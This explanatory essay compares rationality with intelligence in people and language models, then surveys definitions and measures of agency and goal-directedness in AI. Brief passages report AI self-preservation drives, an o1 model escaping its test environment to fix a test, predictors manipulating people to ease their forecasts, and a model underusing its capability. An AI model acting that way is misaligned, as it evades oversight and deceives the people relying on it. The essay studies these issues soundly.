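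Ordinary intelligence tests seldom detect this kind of error. Stanovich explains in the Beautiful Minds interview *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI* that their questions often have no tempting wrong answer, and that the instructions are meant to remove any doubt about what the question means.

Stopping to think doesn't help people who lack the necessary knowledge, which Stanovich calls "mindware". Stanovich and West describe a virus that infects one in 1,000 people and a test that detects every infection but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the one infected person and about 50 healthy people would test positive, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being infected. When people are asked to estimate this chance, their most common answer is 95%. Someone who has never learned to take the rarity of a disease into account could think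 for a long time and still give that answer.

With enough practice, the right method can become automatic. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people with higher cognitive ability were more likely to answer reasoning problems correctly even when they answered intuitively. So a quick answer doesn't always mean that someone failed to reflect, and some people may solve the bat-and-ball problem without having to resist the wrong answer.

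### Best performance and usual performance

Psychologists distinguish between maximal performance, how well people do when they know they should do their best, and typical performance, how well they usually do. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli found in 1988 that supermarket cashiers' top speed had very little correlation with their usual speed.

Intelligence tests measure maximal performance, which is how well a person does after someone explains the task and asks for full effort. In the terms used for artificial systems, this is a potential capability measured under favourable conditions. Rationality in Stanovich's sense depends more on typical performance, because in daily life nobody tells people when a decision needs careful thought.

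This makes rationality hard to test. Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART), which takes up to three hours. Its 20 subtests cover both epistemic rationality, such as avoiding overconfidence, and instrumental rationality, such as waiting for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one now. Four of the subtests measure beliefs that interfere with good reasoning, such as superstitions and conspiracy theories.

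Scattered Thoughts' *Notes on The Rationality Quotient* (2017), a blogger's notes on the book that introduced the CART, objects that the CART is really a test of maximal performance, because anyone with the relevant education can see what most of the questions are testing. The blogger can apply Bayes' rule to an obvious test question, but doubts that this means they would notice every situation in daily life that calls for it.

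If the objection is right, the CART probably overstates how closely rationality in daily life goes with intelligence, because it measures both under similar conditions. A fairer test might hide the virus problem in a long letter from a hospital and see whether the reader asks how common the disease is.

### Correlations with the CART

The CART's creators gave the full version to 350 paid volunteers in a laboratory and 397 people online. The online group also took a short test of cognitive ability. Ritchie reports a correlation of 0.695 between the full CART and a composite of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. A separate group of 372 university students took a shorter CART. Scattered Thoughts reports a correlation of 0.50 between their scores and intelligence. Part of the difference may be that university students vary less in ability than the general public, which tends to lower correlations.

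If the correlation were 1, a person's score on one test could be predicted exactly from their score on the other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that can be predicted from the other. That share is 48% for the full CART and 25% for the short one.

Ritchie thinks the higher figure undermines Stanovich's claim that intelligence tests ignore rationality. He says anyone proposing a new test should show that it predicts important outcomes better than intelligence tests do. Otherwise they risk the "jangle fallacy", the mistake of thinking that two tests measure different things because they have different names. Stanovich and his colleagues had said they weren't trying to improve on the predictions of intelligence tests, an answer Ritchie finds baffling.

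They had also expected a weaker relationship. In 2014, Stanovich and West gave correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and tasks that involve probabilistic or scientific reasoning. In the later interview, Stanovich gives higher figures for those skills and lower ones for some others:

| Component of rational thinking | Correlation with cognitive ability |
|---|---|
| Reasoning about probability, scientific reasoning, judging an argument's logic apart from its conclusion | 0.45 to 0.55 |
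| Avoiding overconfidence, resisting irrelevant wording or numbers, evaluating informal arguments | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Consistent preferences, weighing later rewards against earlier ones | Fairly low |
| Avoiding myside bias | About zero |

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence more favourably when it supports one's own opinion. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment in which people criticised studies more harshly when the results went against their opinions. People with better verbal ability showed this bias just as much as others. Intelligence may help people find faults in a study, but it doesn't seem to make them look equally hard for faults in studies they agree with.

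The way researchers run a test also affects the correlation. Suppose they want to know whether people prefer meat labelled "75% lean" to the same meat labelled "25% fat". If each person sees both labels, intelligent people are more likely to notice that the labels are equivalent and give consistent answers. If each person sees only one label, nobody can notice this. Stanovich and West report that many well-known biases are quite independent of intelligence when tested this way. Scattered Thoughts notes that the CART's creators adapted some of these tests so that the same person sees both versions, which may have increased the correlations.

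### Removing the noise

Ritchie predicted that the overlap with intelligence would be even larger if researchers used a fuller intelligence test and latent variables. A latent variable is an estimate of what several tests have in common. It is useful because errors of measurement make correlations look smaller than they are. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.46 and 0.81, for example, an underlying correlation of 0.54 appears as

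$$0.54 \times \sqrt{0.46 \times 0.81} \approx 0.33.$$

Burgoyne and colleagues used latent variables in a study of 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had attended college. Ten tests measured reasoning, working memory and control of attention, and four others measured rationality. In one of the rationality tests, the Wason selection task, participants see cards marked A, D, 4 and 7 and choose which two to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back. Participants solved an average of only 0.74 out of ten such problems.

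The latent variables for intelligence and rationality had a correlation of 0.54. This is strong, but it means the two share only 29% of their variation, and a model that treated them as identical fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests also correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Ritchie's prediction therefore failed in this study, although the CART covers far more kinds of reasoning and might have given a different result.

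One of the four rationality tests had to be left out because people who did better on the other tests did worse on it. It asked questions like the one about the virus. In one, 1% of people have skin cancer and a test for it is right 99.5% of the time, so someone with a positive result has a 67% chance of having cancer. The researchers scored each answer by its distance from the correct one. A person who ignores how rare the cancer is and answers 99.5% is off by more than 32 points, while someone who just guesses 50% is off by only 17. The scoring could therefore have favoured people who understood less of the question, though Burgoyne and colleagues found similar results with other ways of scoring.

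The remaining three tests didn't contribute equally to the latent variable. It accounted for 74% of the variation in a test of whether people judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone, but only 11% in the card problems. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the variable mainly reflects reasoning about probability, so they could equally have called it "probabilistic reasoning".

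A more recent study found a closer relationship. Timothy Bates analysed data from 1,570 twins who had taken intelligence tests and a test with questions like the one about the bat and ball (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*). A single general ability explained the results on both, and adding a separate factor for rationality didn't improve the explanation. Bates called the rationality test "a great little IQ test". This is good evidence about questions of that type, but the test had only a few items and didn't cover biases such as myside bias, which has almost no correlation with intelligence.

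### Is there one thing called rationality?

Stanovich accepts correlations of 0.50 to 0.60 between intelligence and small sets of probability problems, so he doesn't dispute the figure that Burgoyne and colleagues found. He objects to treating rationality as a single underlying ability. He compares rationality with life stress, which researchers have measured by adding up events such as divorce, illness and the loss of a job. These events don't have a common cause called stress, and someone can lose a job without getting divorced, so the total only summarizes the events. He now greatly regrets calculating a total score for rational thinking, because it suggested a single ability like general intelligence.

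Visser's *Interview with Keith Stanovich* (2016) uses the example of driving skill, which includes braking, cornering and knowing the rules of the road. These would all be part of driving skill even if people who were good at one were often bad at another.

The data partly support him. The CART's total score had a reliability of 0.86, but a test with 20 subtests can reach that figure even when the subtests are only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.23. In the study by Burgoyne and colleagues, the correlations among the four rationality tests averaged 0.24, while those among the three fluid intelligence tests ranged from 0.56 to 0.66.

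However, if rationality is only a sum of different skills, its correlation with intelligence depends on which skills it includes. Suppose a test of rationality has two equally weighted parts, both about probability, and each part has a correlation of 0.5 with intelligence and with the other part. The total score then has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with intelligence. Replacing one part with a measure of myside bias that is uncorrelated with both intelligence and the remaining part lowers this correlation to $0.5/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35.

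The same people could show a strong or a modest relationship between intelligence and "rationality", depending on which skills the test includes. The correlations for separate skills are more informative. They suggest that more intelligent people are clearly better at reasoning about probability but no better at judging their own side fairly.

It's less clear how much of the remaining difference comes from the disposition to think, as Stanovich's model implies. Burgoyne and colleagues mention an earlier study in which questionnaires about thinking habits explained only another 3% of the variation in rationality once students' scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, were taken into account. Questionnaires may be a poor measure, since people who never question their first answer may not know it. But Scattered Thoughts reports that a questionnaire about open-mindedness predicted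 the total score on the CART better than the SAT did. These results are hard to reconcile, and knowledge could also explain part of the remaining difference.

### Three tests of language models

As with people, a language model that solves harder problems may or may not also have more accurate confidence, respond better to evidence or make more consistent choices.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects before and after the model was trained to be a helpful assistant. Before this training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to its answers differed from how often they were right by less than one percentage point on average. Afterwards the difference was about seven points, but the model's average score on a set of multiple-choice examinations barely changed. The training worsened its calibration, which is one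 aspect of epistemic rationality, without making it noticeably less able to answer the questions.

These are the model's internal probabilities, which may differ from the confidence it expresses in words. GPT-4 is also several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how well calibrated current models are. But they show that calibration can change while ability stays roughly the same.

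*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models update on evidence by having them recommend flights to simulated users. In each of several rounds, the model picked one of three flights and then learned which one the user wanted. A program that followed Bayes' rule got steadily better at predicting the user's choices, because each choice gave more information about whether the user cared about things like price or the number of stops. The language models improved much less after the first round.

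Qiu and colleagues then trained some models to imitate the Bayesian program's predictions, including the mistakes it made early on, when it still knew little about the user. These models became much better at the task and at related ones, such as recommending hotels. So the models could learn a better way of updating, though they hadn't picked it up from their ordinary training.

The best-known work on consistent preferences is *Utility Engineering* (2025) by Mazeika and colleagues. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and looked for a utility function that fit the answers. Models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge gave more coherent answers, with fewer cycles like the traveller's among Rome, Oslo and Lima. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in models as they become more capable.

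This conclusion may be too strong, because the models had to choose one outcome or the other. As with the woman choosing between the egg and the album, a forced choice doesn't show whether the model has any preference between the two.

The order of the options may also affect the results, because a model might pick whichever outcome comes first. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers. This is a reasonable way to cancel out the effect of order, but it makes a model that always picks the first option appear exactly indifferent, even though it may not value the two outcomes equally. Answers about imagined outcomes also don't establish that a model would act on the same preferences when given a task.

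### Why things that rise together can still differ

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Foot size and reading ability are still different things, and the relationship mostly disappears among children of the same age.

Larger and newer language models similarly tend to have more training data, more computing power and more careful training. If these improve both problem-solving and the consistency of preferences, the two will rise together across models even if the traits are quite different. A better comparison would change one and see whether the other changes too. The comparison of GPT-4 before and after further training is informative for this reason, although it involves only one model. The work on flight recommendations is similar, because the training targeted belief updating directly.

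A chart of 20 or 30 models also has fewer independent cases than that, because several of the models may come from the same company and share most of their training data.

In people, even a very high correlation between intelligence and rationality wouldn't show that they were the same. *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019), a handbook chapter, argues that they have different places in a model of the mind, however strongly they correlate. Scattered Thoughts gives the example of reading comprehension, which correlates at 0.6 to 0.7 with IQ. Dyslexia is still a useful concept because it picks out the exceptions to that correlation, people who read much worse than their intelligence would suggest.

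A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that two concepts differ. Scores on two versions of the same vocabulary test would also correlate imperfectly, because people guess and have bad days. This is why Burgoyne and colleagues removed measurement error before testing whether the correlation could be 1. Their result shows that their rationality tests measure something besides general intelligence, but that could be knowledge of probability as easily as a willingness to think.

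### Human tests in a machine

In one of the memory tests that Burgoyne and colleagues used, people solve equations, remember a letter after each one, and then repeat up to eight letters in order. This is hard for people because solving the equations takes attention away from the letters, and scores correlated at about 0.5 with scores on reasoning tests. A language model that can see the whole conversation can copy the letters from it, so a perfect score, which would be impressive from a person, would be almost no evidence of how well the model reasons.

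The bat-and-ball problem has a different weakness: it is so well known that models have probably seen the answer in training. One way to check is to change the problem so that the bat costs \$1, instead of \$1 more than the ball, which makes 10 cents the correct answer. A model that still answers 5 cents is probably repeating the solution to the original problem. A person who has read about the problem could make the same mistake, but most people have read far less about it than a model probably has.

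Some of the CART's questions make even less sense for a model. A person who chooses \$50 today over \$100 next month may be acting against their own interests, but a model with no use for money has no such interests, so its choice isn't evidence that it is impatient. Stanovich accepts that it would be easy to coach people to give the approved answers to the four subtests about beliefs. Developers could similarly train a model to reject astrology without improving how it weighs evidence about anything else.

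Framing effects are easier to test in language models than in people. Researchers can ask a model about "75% lean" meat, then start again with an empty history and ask the same model about "25% fat" meat. Both answers come from the same policy, and the first question can't affect the second answer. With people, researchers have to either ask one person twice, who may remember the first question, or compare two different people.

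A model may make a typically human error for a different reason than a person would. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi point out that models trained on human data pick up human biases. If a model has learned to predict what people write, and people often write that the ball costs 10 cents, then that wrong answer may be a good prediction of the text.

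## What makes a system an agent

The answer "10 cents" is a mistake if the model is trying to solve the problem, but perhaps not if it is trying to predict what people write. The model may also not be trying to do anything. A system that has goals and acts on them is usually called an agent, but researchers disagree about what a system needs to qualify.

Under the least demanding definition, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI do treat thermostats as agents. A mousetrap and an automatic door also qualify, so meeting this definition is little evidence that a system has goals.

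The standard theory in philosophy is much stricter because it requires intentional action, which is explained by mental states such as goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) considers this a shortcoming, because AI systems can behave like agents whether or not they have mental states. It describes an alternative from Floridi and Sanders, who require a system to interact with its environment, work without direct outside control and learn from experience. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet these requirements because it doesn't learn. A spam filter that learns from each message does, although it is hard to say what goals it has.

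### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies people use to predict behaviour. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left on the burner takes the physical stance. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven, without knowing whether it has springs or a battery, takes the design stance. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to satisfy those wants.

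Treating a chess program as having beliefs and desires works well for predicting its moves. A player who knows nothing about its code can predict that it won't take her knight, because it would then lose a rook. In Dennett's view, any system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour.

Dennett considers the objection that his account would attribute beliefs and desires even to a lectern, since it behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. He excludes the lectern because we already know it will stay put, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

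The thermostat is harder to exclude. Dennett grants it about half a dozen beliefs at most, and points out that the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little about it is specific to heat. If engineers gave it a camera to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to use for anything else, and it would be more natural to say that it had beliefs about the particular room it heats.

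In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds the condition that a system's goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these and nothing else. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail this condition, since one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

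### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare how well two kinds of description predict a system's actions. A device description gives a rule for responding to inputs, while an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system pursues it, with occasional mistakes. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

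$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the actions averaged over the possible goals, and $M_d$ is their probability averaged over the possible rules.

Suppose an object passes ten forks in a maze. A balloon lies to the left at five forks and to the right at the other five, in no simple order, and the object turns towards it nine times. If the object wants the balloon and makes a mistake 10% of the time, the probability of this exact series of turns is $0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$. If no mechanical rule does better than tossing a coin, the probability is $0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$. The probability that the object is an agent is then about 97.5%. If there were four balloons it might have wanted, and wanting any of the other three did not explain its turns, $M_g$ would be a quarter as large and the probability that it is an agent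 would fall to about 91%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four balloons. When the triangle went straight to one of them, the odds favored the agent description by about 940 to 1. The odds still favored that description when the triangle took 66 steps on a journey that needed only 36. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds favored the device description by more than 100 million to 1.

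The device description also did much better than the agent description when the triangle followed the walls. But the only goals considered were the four balloons, so a triangle whose goal was to stay near walls could not have counted as an agent.

Length of description matters too. Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". They contrast it with one of the neural networks in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network only reacts to the current position, but describing it mechanically takes an enormous list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

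*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead proposes checking whether a system's internal states change as rational beliefs would and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs and some goal. This check doesn't involve comparing predictions.

A record of behaviour may also not be enough to tell whether the object is an agent. If the balloon is on the left at every fork and the object always turns left, "it wants the balloon" and "it turns left" fit the record equally well. Moving the balloon would help distinguish the two explanations.

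### What if its actions had different effects?

Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* considers the idea that a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be without the system. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps far more water in the bottle than no cap would, yet it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Similarly, Filan would earn nothing without his liver, but it would be odd to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance. He concludes that a good definition should refer to a system's internal workings.

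To handle these cases, Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. A bottle cap doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't return to the bottle after someone unscrews it.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Discovering Agents* that this definition doesn't say which part of the system is the agent. They define an agent as a system that would have adopted a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

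Their main example is a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

compared with 0.30 if it tries to go left. Now suppose the researchers make the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three quarters of the time. The two figures swap, so a mouse that wants cheese should try to go left. If it switches after enough trials to notice the change, it passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always heads right would fail, although it did just as well on the original ice.

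The method also distinguishes goals from means. Suppose the researchers start handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese then has no reason to adjust to the ice. If the mouse still adjusts, it probably likes one of the squares for its own sake.

Kenton and colleagues used their method to question a safety proposal for content recommendation systems. Under the proposal, developers would reward a system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if developers build the user model from past clicks, a change in how opinions respond to recommendations will change the model, and then the recommendations. The system may therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

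Whether a thermostat passes the test depends on what counts as the system. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. They say the training process is an agent, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer adapts.

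### Degrees of goal-directedness

The causal test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a number instead. Their measure is higher the better a goal predicts what a system does:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi'(a_t \mid o_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right].$$

Here $U$ is the goal, written as a utility function, and $\pi$ is the system's policy. At step $t$ the system observes $o_t$ and picks action $a_t$ from $n_t$ options. For each level of success at the goal, there is a most random policy that achieves it, and $\pi'$ ranges over these policies. Using the most random policy means assuming nothing about the system except its goal and how well it achieves that goal. The formula uses the policy that best predicts the system's actions and compares its predictions with random guessing.

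Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will do exactly that, so its score is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that wanders at random scores 0. Ten perfect choices in a row would score 6.9, because a random mouse would make all ten only once in 1,024 attempts. Longer tasks provide more evidence of a goal, and easier ones provide less. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid, even the best policies scored lower for reaching it.

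A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense if the score is meant to show whether the mouse's behaviour towards cheese is accidental. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score.

The choice of which goal to measure is a more serious limit. Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards producing the text it already produces. If researchers don't think to measure the goal a system really pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

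Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a maze with no cheese in it. Every route is equally good, so a mouse that is desperate for cheese scores 0, as does one that doesn't care. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a similar point about the brain, which keeps its capacity for agency when the body can't carry out its intentions. These examples do less damage if the score measures evidence of a goal, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. An empty maze gives no evidence either way. (Everitt and colleagues deal with a related problem, that a system may lack ability rather than a goal, by comparing it with what its own abilities allow.)

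Rajcic and Søgaard's question about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or any food, and in a maze with one piece of cheese all three goals predict the same steps. Adding bread would help distinguish wanting cheese from wanting any food, but someone could always describe the goal more specifically. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively.

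### Does a frame of reference make agency unreal?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to what it observes in order to reach that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine.

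When a person uses a stick, the boundary of the agent might include the stick or leave it out. Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables people put in the causal model. One of their examples is a learning program in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. A detailed model of the program contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser model contains only one agent.

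Goals are too easy to attribute, as Kosoy's example of the rock showed. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C could have the goal of doing that, so some principle has to exclude such goals. It is also unclear what counts as adaptation. A fixed policy could count as adaptive because it responds differently to different inputs, or as non-adaptive because it always responds the same way to the same input.

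This argument is convincing as far as it goes, but agency can depend on a frame of reference and still be real. A passenger asleep on a train is motionless relative to the carriage and moving at 100 km/h relative to the track, and both descriptions are true. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong, since some frames allow much better predictions than others. They leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive power as a possible principle.

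Dennett answers that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict everything on Wall Street from the movements of particles. If they never think of people as having beliefs, they will miss that a stockbroker could have ordered the same 500 shares with different finger and voice movements, and with the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs with centres of gravity, which nobody can find by taking an object apart but which are real enough to use in physics.

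*There's no observer-independent fact of the matter* takes the opposite view, that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer. Much of the disagreement goes away if the question includes the frame, because "Is this an agent?" may have no answer by itself. For example, observers can ask whether a particular goal predicts the system's next hundred moves better than a particular rule does, and the correct answer is the same for all of them.

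*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that if a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on without end. This is a good objection to the claim that observers create agents by drawing boundaries, but it doesn't affect the weaker claim that observers need a boundary to describe an agent.

### Six cases

The table applies the tests to six systems. The boundary is around the device or program, without its designers, except for evolution, where it is around the population of moths. "With tools" means software lets the language model take actions, such as running code, and returns the results to it.

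| System | Senses and acts? | Does a goal predict it better than a mechanism? | Adapts if its actions have different effects? | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | About equally well | No | High for temperature, over few options |
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | Zero, as it has only one option |
| Evolution of moths | Arguably | Often | Yes, over generations | High for camouflage while the trees stay the same |
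| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Only if it can use new rules | High for winning |
| Language model without tools | Yes, in text | Often, if the prompt sets a task | Only if someone reports the effects | Depends on what is measured |
| Language model with tools | Yes | Often | Often | Can be high for the task it has |

Evolution does better than the thermostat on the causal test. If dark moths became easy to see, pale ones would spread without anyone redesigning anything. A chess program that searches through possible moves could adapt to a version of the game where the aim is to lose, if someone gave it the new rules, while one that relies on a fixed neural network would keep playing to win.

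A language model with tools can observe the effects of its output, which a model without tools usually cannot do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to learn the rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game from the results of its own moves. Whether its policy adapted depends on whether "policy" means its parameters, which stayed the same, or its behavior from one move to the next.

Stricter definitions of agency have excluded language models. *Transforming Agency* (2024) concludes that they aren't autonomous agents, because they don't produce themselves through their own activity or generate their own goals, and only partly start their own interactions. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) also concludes that the language models of the time weren't agents, but says that combining them with an agent architecture and modules for using tools might produce an agent.

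### Intelligence without goals

Agency and intelligence can vary separately. A thermostat is a weak agent by the more generous definitions, but it has very little intelligence because it scores well in only one kind of environment. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak describes the opposite combination, intelligence with little agency, by comparing GPT to a forklift. Barak is much weaker than a champion who can carry 300 kg for 24 metres, but with a forklift he is stronger than the champion, and he still decides what to lift.

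Barak thinks that GPT models can supply intelligence in the same way. Developers use most of the computing power to train them to continue text, and many problems can be put in that form. A model that became extremely good at this could help any human or artificial agent reach its goals, even if the model had no goals of its own. It can still play the part of an agent if prompted to. Barak adds that if many agents get most of their intelligence from the same model, a world of competing agents is more likely than one with a single dominant agent, though not necessarily safer.

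Comparing an AI system to a forklift is less convincing if the system has picked up some habits from people. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues worry that models trained to imitate people will imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training that rewards answers for pleasing people could make this worse. They propose an alternative called Scientist AI, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

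The predictor's training data would separate facts from claims. If someone has written "I must not be switched off", the predictor would learn that a particular person wrote this on a particular date. It would have to explain the sentence as evidence rather than learn to continue it. Any planning would happen in separate software that people can inspect. The predictor would also estimate the harm an answer might cause, so that the software could withhold the answer.

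Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, given certain assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would not reward it for doing so. They also specify what the method for separating facts from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method.

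### Does greater capability bring agency?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems that only give people information will lose out to systems that act. Agents can also learn from the results of their actions, including how to learn better, so Gwern expects them to be more intelligent as well as more useful.

*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources available. The tool is one of those resources, and it may be better than anything else at carrying out the plan, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, adds that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven. It mentions that OpenAI's o1 model once got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

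These are good reasons to expect more agents, but they don't show that a highly capable system must be one. A plan to "let the AI do it" has no effect until somebody follows it. Even if agents outcompete other systems in the market, each could consist of a small program that sets goals and a large predictor that does most of the computation. The theorems about world models show that a system that succeeds at goals has a model of the world, but they don't show that a system with such a model has goals.

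A more direct argument is that prediction itself creates an incentive to act. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a system whose only goal is to reduce its future errors could do so by making the world more predictable, or by manipulating people into asking easier questions. For example, if a program that forecasts bank failures announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Developers who then reward the program for accuracy may be rewarding it for causing the failure.

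Bengio and colleagues would avoid this by training the program only on a fixed set of data, such as records of past failures. Its forecasts can't change those records, so it gains nothing in training from a forecast that fulfils itself. The incentive in this example comes from how developers train the program, and even a more accurate program wouldn't have it if they trained it on fixed data.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says it is far from obvious that a system with enough cognitive ability must be agentic, but that people will likely create increasingly agentic systems. *From AGI to ASI* agrees that agency may not be necessary for superhuman performance, but expects developers to move towards it anyway because of economic pressure to reduce human oversight.

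A predictor without goals can also become part of an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on the causal test, argues that a whole system can have more agency than its parts. Suppose a program uses the predictor to choose a plan, tries the plan, and uses the predictor again when the plan fails. Together, the program and predictor adapt to the effects of their actions, even though the predictor would give the same answers however those answers were used.

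## Measuring how much of its capability a system uses

A system can pursue the task in its prompt and still use only part of its ability, as Gemini 1.5 Pro seemed to do when it measured each block only once. Everitt and colleagues quantified this kind of shortfall with a measure they call goal-directedness. It compares a system's behaviour with what the system's own abilities would allow, whereas the general tests of agency compare behaviour with chance or a mechanical rule.

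### A share of the possible gain

The formula is

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_c} \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}.$$

$R$ is the score on the task, $\pi$ is the system's policy, and $\pi_0$ is a policy that acts at random. $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities as the system. The numerator is how far the system beats random choice, and the denominator is how far it would do so if it fully used its capabilities.

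One of the tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose there are five blocks, with heights of 9.5, 9.0, 7.5, 6.5 and 5.0 cm. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. A certain model would average 18 cm if it made full use of its ability to measure, but its towers average 17.1 cm:

$$GD = \frac{17.1 - 15}{18 - 15} = 0.7.$$

The best tower is 18.5 cm tall, but the model's estimates have errors, so it wouldn't find that tower every time even with full effort. Suppose a second model is worse at estimating heights and could average only 17.1 cm with full effort. If its towers average 17.1 cm, it scores 1. The two models build equally good towers, but only the first leaves some of its ability unused.

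Nobody can observe the figure of 18 cm directly, so Everitt and colleagues simulated it. They first asked each model to estimate the heights of single blocks and recorded its errors. The simulation added errors drawn from this record to the true heights, picked the two blocks that now looked tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. In one run, the 9.0 cm block might look like 8.4 cm and the 7.5 cm block like 8.6 cm, which would give a tower of 17 cm. The score for full use was the average tower height over 10,000 runs.

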